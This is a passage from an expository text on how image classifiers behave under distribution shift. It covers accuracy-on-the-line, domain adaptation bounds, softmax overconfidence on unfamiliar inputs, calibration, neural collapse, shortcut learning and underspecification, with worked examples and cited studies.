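| The ten images per category with the highest share | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers had removed incorrect images from all three sets by hand, so a choice that most users of a benchmark would never hear about moved the average score by nearly 14 points. The matched set remains puzzling because its images had about the same share as the originals (71%) but were still much harder for the networks. As few as ten workers judged an image, so the shares are rough estimates, and matching them doesn't guarantee equal difficulty.

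### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues also offered a simple model of why the results fall on a line. Suppose each classifier has a skill $s$, each image has a difficulty $\tau$, and the chance of a correct answer is $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the accuracy $a$ satisfies

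$$\Phi^{-1}(a) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}.$$

The probit function, $\Phi^{-1}$, turns 50% into 0, about 84% into 1 and about 98% into 2. On this scale, the accuracy on each test set is a linear function of skill, so the accuracies on any two test sets are linear functions of each other.

The ImageNet results fit this pattern well. On the probit scale, the best network fell from 0.95 to 0.59, and AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, fell from 0.16 to −0.15. Both lost about a third of a unit. The best network lost fewer percentage points than AlexNet but at least as much on the probit scale, so the apparent advantage of later networks depends partly on the choice of scale.

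In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern much more widely, using over 3,000 trained models. For 219 ImageNet classifiers, a straight line relating accuracy on the original and new test sets accounted for 99.6% of the variance on the probit scale. A line fitted nearly as well for satellite images from later years (98.4%). Training on more images from the original source, or for longer, moved a model along the line, not off it. Even old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as modern networks.

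Miller and colleagues reported exceptions in the same paper. One test was to detect tumours in tissue samples from a hospital absent from the training data, where the staining and imaging differ. Models that were 95% accurate on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. The line also fitted badly, accounting for only 44% of the variance, when the researchers added random noise to small photographs. It accounted for 93% when they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the photographs.

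Later work found cases where models that scored better on familiar data scored worse on unfamiliar data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed this on several datasets. They pointed out that many studies would miss the pattern because they select models by their score on familiar data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced the pattern with coloured MNIST digits whose colour was a weak clue to the label. With few wrong labels in the training data, accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar digits rose together, but with many wrong labels, one rose as the other fell. The same happened with satellite images, though not when the researchers stopped training before the networks had memorised the wrong labels.

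A line is also of limited use for a new kind of input, because drawing it requires knowing the accuracy of several classifiers on the new inputs, and measuring that requires labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to find the line without labels. Where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of networks give the same answer follows the same line. Where accuracy doesn't follow a line, as with the tissue samples, agreement doesn't either, so the user at least has a warning not to rely on one.

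### A guarantee and when it is empty

Such regularities hold until someone finds an exception, so a theorem would be more reassuring. The best-known one comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers with two labels, for instance "7" and "not 7". Let $S$ be the source of the training data and $T$ the new source, called the target. For every classifier $h$ in a family $H$, such as all the networks of one design,

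$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The first term on the right, $\varepsilon_S(h)$, is the error rate on the training source, which an ordinary test estimates. The divergence $d(S,T)$ measures how differently two classifiers from the family can behave on the two sources:

$$d(S,T) = 2\,\sup_{h,h'\in H}\bigl|P_S\bigl(h(x)\neq h'(x)\bigr) - P_T\bigl(h(x)\neq h'(x)\bigr)\bigr|.$$

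If some pair of classifiers disagrees on 5% of the source images and 45% of the target images, and no pair has a wider gap, then $d$ is 0.8 and half of it is 0.4. The last term, $\lambda$, is the best joint error, which is the lowest $\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T$ that any single classifier in the family achieves.

The proof is short. Call the classifier with the best joint error $h^*$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of $d$, their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most $d/2$. On the source they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound, since the two errors of $h^*$ sum to $\lambda$. (The full theorem has a further term for estimating $d$ from a limited number of images.)

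Ben-David and colleagues also showed how to estimate the divergence without labels. Take equal numbers of images from both sources and train a second classifier to tell which source each image came from. If the best such separator is wrong on a share $e$ of the images, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d = 1 - 2e.$$

Strictly, the separator must come from the family of classifiers that mark where two members of $H$ disagree. If the separator does no better than chance, $e$ is 50% and the divergence is zero. If it is wrong on 10% of the images, half the divergence is 0.8. With a source error of 0.5% and a best joint error of 1%, the theorem then guarantees only that the target error is at most 81.5%.

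If the separator makes no mistakes, half the divergence equals 1. The right-hand side is then at least 100%, and no error rate can exceed 100%, so the bound gives no information. The family also then contains two classifiers that agree on every source image and disagree on every target image, so we can't tell from source data which of them to trust.

Two sources of scanned handwriting can probably be told apart perfectly in most cases. A slightly greyer background or a thicker pen can be enough, even if it doesn't affect how accurately a network reads the writing. The bound is then as uninformative for a harmless change of scanner as it is for a medieval manuscript.

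Measuring the best joint error requires labels from the target. The error should be small if the labels keep their meaning, as they do in an appearance shift. But it can be large in a concept shift, such as when a shape that means 8 in Western digits means 4 in Bengali. Miller and colleagues add that bounds of this type can closely estimate the new accuracy only when it is close to the old one. In their experiments, the new accuracy was often far lower but still predictable.

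### Predicting the error on an unread collection

Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza tried to predict the error directly from measurements that don't need transcriptions of the target, including a network's error on its own collection, its size, and the text and image divergences. To measure the text divergence, they could use other writing in the target's language. According to their abstract, the predictions were within 10 points of the true character error rate in 70% of cases. This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem has to hold for every classifier in the family and every pair of sources, even the worst, while the predictions only have to work on average for networks and collections like those in the study.

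The 70% figure also needs some care, because the result in the paper's main text is weaker than the one in the abstract. In the main text, the margin that covers 70% of predictions is somewhere between 10 and 15 points. The average error was 10.9 points. If 70% of the predictions were within 10 points, and these were off by 5 points on average, the other 30% must have been off by about 25 points on average.

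Still, the predictions are clearly better than guessing. Over VAN's 42 pairs of collections, guessing the average of 62.5% every time would miss by about 19 points, compared with 10.9 for the predictions. But all 336 cases come from the same seven collections, so they are limited evidence of how well the predictions would work on an eighth. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compared methods for predicting accuracy on photographs after a shift, found that the methods failed when groups within the data had a strong but accidental link to the labels, as when one kind of animal nearly always appears against one kind of background. Without such links, the methods ranked models moderately well.

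How much it matters that a prediction is off by 11 points depends on the decision. The lowest error rate in the 336 cases was 21.3%, so a rough prediction was enough to show that none of these networks would produce a usable transcription. A user whose network might work needs a more precise estimate, because an 8% error rate may be tolerable and 19% probably isn't. Transcribing a few pages of the new collection by hand and counting the network's mistakes is a safer way to tell the two apart.

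## Why wrong answers come with high confidence

A user who has no labels for new material might turn to the confidence that the classifier reports with each answer. For digits like those in the training data, this confidence can be nearly accurate, meaning that about 92% of the answers a digit reader gives with 92% confidence are right. For letters it is badly wrong, because the reader's average confidence is often above 80% even though almost every label it can give them is a mistake.

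### What softmax leaves out

Softmax uses only the gaps between logits, so a classifier can give high confidence to a category even when every logit is low. Suppose a classifier with three categories computes logits of 5, 1 and 0 for an image. The exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, so the first category gets 148.4/152.1, or 97.6%. For another image the logits are −15, −19 and −20. The exponentials are tiny but have the same ratios, so the first category again gets 97.6%. If we think of a logit as the amount of support for a category, the first image fits the first category well and the second image fits none of the three.

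Training doesn't control the overall level of the logits either, because adding the same amount to all of an image's logits leaves the loss unchanged. Unfamiliar images may still tend to get lower logits, and some methods for detecting unknown inputs rely on this, but softmax discards the overall level.

The exponential also turns modest leads into high confidence. If one of ten logits exceeds the other nine by $g$, and those nine are equal, the confidence is

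$$\frac{1}{1+9e^{-g}}.$$

When the other nine logits are equal, a lead of 2 over them gives the top digit 45% confidence, a lead of 4 gives 86% and a lead of 6 gives 98%. A capital A can therefore be labeled a 4 with high confidence if it fits the weights for 4 somewhat better than the weights for the other digits, even if it doesn't look much like a 4. Confidence near 10% would require all ten logits to be nearly equal, and ordinary training on digits doesn't train the network to produce that result for letters.

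There is a sense in which high confidence on a letter need not be an error at all. Training on cross-entropy makes the softmax output an estimate of how probable each label is for a given image, and every training image was a digit. The estimate is therefore

$$P(y = k \mid x,\ x \text{ is a digit}).$$

Even a perfect estimate of the probability that a shape is a 4, assuming it is a digit, could be 95% for an A. This would happen if nearly everyone who wrote that shape while meaning a digit had meant a 4. The mistake would be to read the 95% as the chance that the answer is right, because an A is not a digit. This defence is weaker for random noise. Noise is not a plausible way to write any digit, so assuming it is one gives no good reason to favour one digit over the others, and high confidence is harder to excuse.

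### Digit networks shown letters and noise

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured how confident a network trained on handwritten digits is when given other inputs. The network had three layers of 256 units and misread 1.69% of the MNIST test digits. Its average confidence was 86% on Omniglot (handwritten characters from 50 alphabets), 92% on notMNIST (letters in computer typefaces), and 91% on random noise.

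Despite these figures, confidence still helps to separate digits from unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC was 96% for Omniglot, 85% for notMNIST and 90% for the noise, compared with 50% for guessing. This is possible because the network is even more confident about most digits. If a typical digit gets 99.9% and a typical foreign character gets 97%, the 97% seems high by itself but is low for this network.

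Hendrycks and Gimpel reached much the same conclusion. Confidence is misleading as a probability of being right, but a designer can use its ranking of inputs to set a rejection rule. The ranking was clearly weaker for the printed letters, which received higher confidence than the digits in about 15% of letter-digit pairs. Low confidence also doesn't show what is wrong with an input. The network's average confidence was 86% both on digits it misread and on Omniglot.

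### Foreign characters at maximum confidence

AUROC averages over all pairs, so it can be high even when a few unknown images get the highest scores. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, examined these highest scores. They trained a standard convolutional network on MNIST and tested it first on digits alone. With a suitable confidence cut-off, the network classified about 90% of the test digits without error. They then removed Omniglot characters that a person would take for digits and mixed the remaining 31,460 images with the test digits. Omniglot images made up 76% of the new test set, and any label for one counted as wrong.

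No cut-off brought the error rate close to zero again, and the lowest it reached was 6.1%. At the strictest possible cut-off, a confidence of exactly 1, the network classified 5,644 images, and 343 of them were Omniglot characters. No cut-off can separate those characters from the 5,301 digits with the same score. Confidence can reach exactly 1 because computers round numbers. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when the other nine probabilities add up to less than about one part in ten million, which requires the largest logit to exceed the others by 18 or more.

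However, the 6.1% depends on the mixture of digits and Omniglot images. About 53% of the digits reached the maximum, compared with 1.1% of the Omniglot images. If there had been equal numbers of each, foreign characters would have made up only about 2% of the images at maximum confidence. The experiment is consistent with the high AUROC that Hendrycks and Gimpel found, because most foreign characters score below most digits. But a small share of them reach the maximum, and no rule based on confidence can separate these from the digits that also reach it.

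### Confidence far from the training data

Wang and colleagues suggested a geometric explanation. A classifier learns a boundary between categories, and its confidence grows with distance from that boundary. A strange input can lie far from both the training examples and the boundary, and it then gets a confident label. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a result of this kind for a large class of networks. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a function that many networks apply to the numbers in each layer, keeping positive numbers and replacing negative ones with zero.

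A network with one input number $x$ and two categories, A and B, is enough to show the effect. Let it have two hidden units and two logits:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x-1),\quad h_2 = \max(0,\,3-x),\quad z_A = 2h_1,\quad z_B = 2h_2.$$

Suppose the training examples of B lie around $x = 1$ and those of A around $x = 3$. At $x = 1$ the logits are 0 for A and 4 for B, so the network outputs B with 98.2% confidence. At $x = 3$ it outputs A with the same confidence, and at $x = 2$ the two tie. Beyond 3, the second unit stays at zero and A leads by $2(x-1)$, which grows without limit. If a typical B is multiplied by ten, it lands at $x = 10$, where there are no training examples. The lead there is 18, and the network's confidence in A is above 99.99999%.

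The general proof follows the same steps. Each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns, and each holds in a convex region of the input space with flat sides. Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. The scaled input moves along a straight line, which cannot leave a convex region and come back to it. Since the number of regions is finite, the input must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In this last region the logit of category $k$ is

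$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k\cdot x + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The category with the largest $v_k\cdot x$ eventually wins, its lead over every other category grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and so

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k-v_j)\cdot x\,-\,(a_k-a_j)}} \;\longrightarrow\; 1.$$

The argument fails only if two categories tie for the largest $v_k\cdot x$. Such ties affect a negligible share of directions unless two categories have identical weights in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

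Not every classifier has this property. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms that fade with distance from the training examples $x_l$:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_l w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}.$$

Far from the data, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and softmax gives nearly equal probabilities. For comparison, one example of B is at $x = 1$ and one of A is at $x = 3$. Each has weight 4 for its own category and 0 for the other, and $\gamma = 1$. The confidence is 98.1% at $x = 3$, about the same as before, but 50% at $x = 10$.

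Hein and colleagues also calculated how far is far enough. With $K$ categories, every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training example satisfies

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{\ln(1+K\epsilon)}\right).$$

The value of $c$ is the largest total, for any pair of categories, of the absolute differences between their weights over all the training examples. In the small example $c$ is 8, so both probabilities are within one percentage point of 50% at any distance above about 2.45. Hein and colleagues described a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks as a very important open problem.

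Later work has narrowed where the theorem applies in practice. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single layer normalisation step anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its expected output within a fixed bound, however far the input is from the training data. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers in a layer to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The proof covers networks trained to predict a quantity, such as a person's age, and not classifiers. If a classifier's logits behaved the same way, scaling an input could no longer push its confidence all the way to 1, but the bound might still be too high to prevent confident wrong answers. With ten categories, a logit that is 10 higher than each of the others already gives a confidence of 99.96%.

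### Letters are not far away

Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. To check how much this matters, they scaled up images of random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. When they then forced the pixels back into the permitted range, the MNIST network was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of the images. Scaling can therefore produce valid images that get high confidence, but this isn't guaranteed.

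Distance from the digits is a poor explanation for high confidence on letters, however. The digit network's average confidence was 99.1% on digits, 82.1% on handwritten letters from EMNIST (a companion collection to MNIST), 65% on pictures of clothing, 49% on grey photographs and 46% on smoothed noise. If distance were the main cause, we would expect letters to get the lowest confidence of the four unfamiliar kinds of image, because they look most like digits.

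Hein and colleagues also trained a network to give equal probabilities to noise images and to the most troublesome variations of them. Its confidence on noise and photographs fell to about 10%, the lowest possible value with ten categories, but on letters it fell only to 75%. This is probably because letters consist of the same strokes as digits, so they activate features that the network needs to tell digits apart. Some letters, such as O and I, are nearly identical to digits and must raise the average. But foreign characters still reached maximum confidence in a test by Wang and colleagues that excluded look-alikes.

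A recent measurement gives almost the same figure for letters. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary training with a method they developed to reduce confidence on unknown inputs. The table lists their digit network with ordinary training alongside the two earlier networks.

| Average confidence on | Hendrycks and Gimpel | Hein and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
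|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | not reported | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Handwritten characters | 86% (Omniglot) | 82.1% (EMNIST) | 82.2% (EMNIST) |
| Pictures of clothing | not tested | 65.4% | 58.8% |
| Grey photographs | 87% | 49.2% | 41.4% |
| Random noise | 83% and 91% | 46.3% | 11% and 27% |

The results for noise range from 11% to 91%, so the well-known finding that digit networks are confident about noise depends heavily on the network and the kind of noise. For handwritten characters, the three studies' results differ by at most four percentage points. Tang and colleagues' training method lowered confidence on letters to 50%, but errors on digits rose from 0.67% to 1.00%.

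The same problem appeared with photographs. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 98% on its own test images and between 77% and 86% on house numbers, textures, classrooms and objects from other categories. The gap was wider for an ImageNet network, with 80% on familiar photographs and 36% to 48% on unfamiliar ones. However, familiar images also get lower confidence when there are 1,000 categories to choose from, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily make unfamiliar ones easier to detect. A cut-off low enough to accept 95% of the familiar photographs would also accept between 53% and 72% of the unfamiliar ones. These are recent measurements of older network designs, and the newest image classifiers may behave differently.

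### Calibration on familiar data

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: among answers with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, define by sorting $n$ test images into groups $B_1, \dots, B_m$ of similar confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_j)-\text{conf}(B_j)\bigr|.$$

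Here acc is the share of correct answers in a group and conf is the group's average confidence. Suppose a classifier labels 60 of 100 images with 95% confidence and gets 57 right, then labels the other 40 with 70% confidence and gets 24 right. The first group's accuracy is 95%, equal to its confidence, and the second group's is 60%, 10 points below its confidence. The ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 points.

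Temperature scaling is the simplest fix. It divides all logits by a constant $T$ before softmax, choosing the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a separate set of labelled images. With $T = 2$, the logits 5, 1 and 0 become 2.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 97.6% to 82%. The predicted label never changes, because dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in order.

Good calibration on familiar data does little to prevent overconfidence on letters. The digit network of Tang and colleagues had an expected calibration error of only 0.21 points on MNIST without any recalibration. If a tenth of its inputs were letters, and it labelled all of them wrongly, its overall accuracy would be about 89.4% and its average confidence 97.7%, a gap of more than 8 points. The gap would appear without any change to the network, because calibration describes how well confidence matches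 accuracy on average over a particular source of inputs, and that source would have changed.

No temperature can close this gap for the letters. Since none of the answers are right, the calibrated confidence would be zero, but with ten categories the highest softmax probability cannot fall below 10%. A very high temperature would bring confidence on the letters close to 10%, but it would also lower confidence on the digits. Hein and colleagues note that temperature rescaling also cannot detect the inputs their ReLU theorem describes, because any fixed $T$ divides the leads by a constant, and scaling the input further makes up for it.

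When only the appearance of the inputs changes, every input still has a correct label, so a classifier could stay calibrated, but often it doesn't. Hekler and colleagues tested six image classifiers on ImageNet and on damaged or newly collected photographs of the same categories. The three newer networks were underconfident on familiar images, whereas most reports of overconfidence come from older networks. One of the newer networks, ConvNeXt, had an expected calibration error of 9.4 points, which temperature scaling cut to 1.6.

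This underconfidence helped under a shift, because accuracy fell faster than confidence and the two moved closer together. On the new ImageNet photographs that Recht and colleagues collected, the ECE of the newer networks fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of the older ones rose by 1.6 to 5.1. Temperature scaling removed the underconfidence, and on the most heavily damaged images it left the ECE of a network called EVA 3.4 points higher than no correction did. The advantage of the newer networks may also depend on pre-training with huge numbers of similar photographs. When Hekler and colleagues adapted two of them to photographs of skin lesions, calibration got worse again as errors increased.

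*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that temperature scaling fitted on clear satellite images did not help a classifier under fairly heavy simulated cloud. Its expected calibration error was 40.0 points before the correction and 40.3 after. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained classifiers helped, but large errors remained.

In a broader comparison, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms, chest X-rays and wildlife photographs. For single networks, the most effective step was adding a few unrelated images, photographs of textures, to the calibration data. This improved calibration when hospitals, scanners or locations changed, but often made it worse on familiar images. The labels stayed the same in all eight tasks, so the improvement is evidence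 about changes in appearance, not about unfamiliar categories such as letters shown to a digit reader.

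## What learned features keep about categories not in training

A digit reader probably gives letters high confidence because their strokes activate the features that separate the digits. If θ and ψ produced identical features, no rejection rule or matching method that uses only those features could tell them apart. If their features differ, a designer can add Greek letters by replacing only the final scoring step.

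### Bars of two heights

Suppose a classifier sorts drawings of bars into "short" (height 1) and "tall" (height 3), and every bar in the training data has width 1. The classifier's only feature is the height $t$, so its output doesn't depend on the width $w$. Its logit for "tall" minus its logit for "short" is $4(t-2)$, which is −4 for short bars and 4 for tall ones. It labels both kinds correctly with 98.2% confidence, for a loss of 0.018 per image.

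Suppose we add a third category, slabs, with height 3 and width 2. A slab differs from a tall bar only in width, so both have a feature value of 3, and the network classifies the slab as "tall" with 98.2% confidence. Training on thousands of labelled slabs wouldn't help the network separate the two shapes as long as the feature stays the same, because every calculation that starts from 3 gives the same result for both. Ignoring width caused no errors in the original training, where all the widths were equal.

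Training doesn't force the network to lose the width, however. If the network had a second feature equal to $w$ and the final step gave it no weight, the loss would be exactly the same, and the network could learn slabs from a few examples. Two common conditions favour losing the width. Many training procedures use weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, so weights that don't help lower the loss shrink towards zero. Also, if the training bars vary in width at random, any response to width in the logits only adds errors.

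### Neural collapse

Real networks can come close to keeping only an image's label. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks, using three designs, seven image collections (including MNIST and ImageNet) and a range of learning rates. They continued training long after the networks had labelled nearly every training image correctly, and recorded the last layer's features during training.

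They found a pattern that they named neural collapse. The features of all the training images in a category shrank towards their average. These averages, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible. The final step's weights for each category lined up with that category's average, so the network's answer became almost the same as picking the nearest average. With $C$ categories, the angle $\varphi$ between any two averages approaches

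$$\cos\varphi = -\frac{1}{C-1},$$

which for ten digits is about 96 degrees.

To track the shrinking, Papyan and colleagues compared the spread of features within categories, $\Sigma_W$, with the spread between the category averages, $\Sigma_B$:

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\bigr).$$

For a single feature, the measure is the variance within categories divided by the variance between them, then divided by the number of categories, $C$. If short and tall bars had average features of 1 and 3, with a variance of 0.01 within each kind, the variance between the two averages would be 1 and the measure would be (0.01/1)/2 = 0.005. The measure fell as training went on, for every design and collection. Accuracy on test images usually rose during this phase, by a median of 0.35 percentage points, but it fell for two of the three ImageNet networks.

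At full collapse, the features of a 7 show only that it is a 7. Its slant, its thickness and any bar through it have disappeared. But this describes training images. According to *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), a network whose features collapse on the training images of CIFAR-10 does not show the same collapse on test images of the same ten categories. Images of an unseen category have even less reason to land exactly on one of the averages. The paper also found several settings in which more collapse in training went with worse results on new tasks. (Neural collapse is unrelated to model collapse, the deterioration of generative models that train on their own output, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains.)

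### Supervision collapse

*CrossTransformers* (Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman, 2020) tested a prototypical network on categories it had not seen in training. This kind of network averages the features of a few labelled examples of each category and gives a new image the label of the nearest average. After training on 712 ImageNet categories, the network labelled 46.4% of images correctly in tasks built from other ImageNet categories. An ordinary classifier trained on all the categories scored 84.2% on comparable tasks when its choices were limited to the categories in each task.

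Their explanation is supervision collapse, in which the features represent an image by its resemblance to the training categories and lose other information that might identify it. They give a natural version of the bars example. If a network only has to tell insects from other insects and cars from other cars, it can give a beetle and a Volkswagen Beetle the same features without increasing the loss.

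The gap of 38 points overstates the loss of information, because the ordinary classifier had also seen far more labelled images of the categories in question. In a more informative experiment, Doersch and colleagues took 1,000 images from 130 unseen categories, all of them devices. For each image, they found the nine with the closest features in a pool containing 130 images from each of 842 categories, seen and unseen. For 55.3% of the images, at least two of the nine neighbours came from the same wrong training category, which would happen less than 4% of the time if the neighbours were random. Screws, for example, matched buckeyes, which are nuts that grow on trees, whether the photograph showed one buckeye or a pile.

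Still, 34.1% of the images had at least one neighbour from the correct category, compared with about 1% for random neighbours. The features therefore kept a good deal of information about devices, although the network had never trained on any. Nearest neighbours reflect the differences that dominate the distances between features. The features can also contain smaller differences, which a classifier with enough labelled examples might find.

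Doersch and colleagues reduced the problem by treating every image as its own category in half of the training rounds. In those rounds, the network had to match two differently cropped and coloured versions of the same image. This is a form of self-supervised learning, in which the training task comes from the images themselves rather than from human labels. The share of images with two or more neighbours from one wrong training category fell to 43.3%, and the share with a correct neighbour rose to 48.8%.

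Adding the matching task raised accuracy most on material unlike the training photographs. Accuracy rose from 49.9% to 68.5% on Omniglot's handwritten characters, but only from 52.5% to 53.7% on unseen ImageNet categories. Cropping and recolouring the images without the matching task gave only 51.8% on Omniglot, so most of the improvement there came from having to tell individual images apart. When the features were normalised differently at test time, accuracy still rose by 8 points on Omniglot but fell by 2 on unseen ImageNet categories.

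Some of the loss comes from the network's design rather than the labels. A prototypical network averages its features over all positions in the image before comparing them. The CrossTransformer, which compares matching parts of images instead, scored 76.5% on Omniglot without self-supervised training, against 57.2% for the prototypical network. The two designs differ in several ways, but averaging over positions makes it harder to recover the arrangement of strokes, which matters a great deal for characters.

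### Shortcuts

In both kinds of collapse, information disappears, but a network can also fail because it relies on the wrong information. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere.

The bars can also be classified by a shortcut. Short bars contain 1 unit of ink and tall ones 3, so the rule "tall if there are more than 2 units of ink" classifies every bar correctly in training and on an ordinary test. But a short bar of width 3 also contains 3 units, so the rule misclassifies it as tall. The network that ignores width would classify it correctly. Shortcut learning therefore predicts errors on known categories that losing information about width would not cause, and these errors follow a particular cue, here the amount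 of ink.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network to classify drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new drawings with the same arrangement well, but did no better than guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned where the shapes were. A convolutional network, which slides the same filters over the whole image, could not have used this shortcut, so the design of a network partly determines which rule it learns.

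Shortcuts also help explain which label an unfamiliar input gets. Geirhos and colleagues describe an abstract pattern that standard networks classify as a guitar with high certainty, presumably because it contains curves or stripes that distinguish guitars in the training photographs. They argue that such networks do generalise, but in an unintended direction. More data from the same source wouldn't fix this if the cue still predicts the label there, but training images that break the link between cue and label might.

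### Fifty networks with the same score

The training data may also leave the choice of rule open. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere. Take a second bar classifier, whose lead for "tall" is

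$$4(t-2) - 6(w-1).$$

All the training bars have width 1, so the second term is zero and this network gives the same output as the first on all of them. On the slab, its lead is 4 − 6 = −2, so it classifies the slab as "short" with 88% confidence, whereas the first network classified it as "tall". Which of the two networks training produces may depend on the random starting weights.

Unlike the other accounts, this one predicts that networks trained in the same way should disagree on unfamiliar inputs. To test this, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. They then tested the copies on damaged versions of the ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

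| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undamaged | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Much brighter | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Heavy motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

Scores on undamaged photographs were little help in predicting which copy of a network would do best on pixelated ones. The copies differed more in their individual answers than in their averages. Two copies gave different labels for about 25% of the ImageNet photographs in the categories that ObjectNet covers, and for about 51% of the ObjectNet photographs.

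But underspecification explains only a small part of the drop. Pixelation lowered the accuracy of all 50 networks by roughly 56 points on average, while the networks differed from one another by only a few points. Something they had in common must account for most of the damage, whether a shared shortcut or a lack of pixelated images in training. D'Amour and colleagues call a failure structural when a misleading cue helps on the ordinary test, such as surgical ink around skin lesions that doctors already suspected of being cancerous. Training well then favors using the cue in every network, so retraining with another seed wouldn't remove it.

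This problem overlaps considerably with shortcut learning, since the training images of stars and moons also left open whether a network would use position or shape. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks trained by the same procedure can even learn different shortcuts. In another test, two classifiers of retinal photographs had nearly the same calibration on four familiar types of camera but clearly different calibration on a fifth. These tests all used known categories. By the same reasoning, two digit readers with equal MNIST scores may well label the same θ differently, but the experiments don't measure how often this happens.

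### How separability changes from layer to layer

To measure what each layer of a network keeps about new categories, researchers usually train a linear probe. They freeze the network, take the features at one layer, and train a new linear classifier on them with labelled examples of the new categories. High accuracy means that the features still separate these categories, while low accuracy means only that a weighted sum of the features can't separate them.

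In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) probed the layers of several deep networks. In a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, probes for the ten original categories reached 98% of the final accuracy by the seventh layer. The remaining layers, which they called the tunnel, mostly compressed the features until they varied in only about as many directions as there were categories. Probes for ten categories from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other labels, were usually most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel.

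Training on fewer categories made the tunnel longer. In a 34-layer network, compression began after 30 layers when it was trained on 100 categories, but after about 20 when it was trained on ten. Adding more images of the ten categories did not shorten the tunnel. This fits the bars example, because training on more bars of the same width would not make the network any more likely to represent width.

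The effect is not universal. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks under different conditions and fitted 8,604 probes. If $a_m$ is the accuracy at the best layer for a new collection and $a_p$ the accuracy at the last layer before the output, the share that survives is

$$r = 100 \times \frac{a_p}{a_m}.$$

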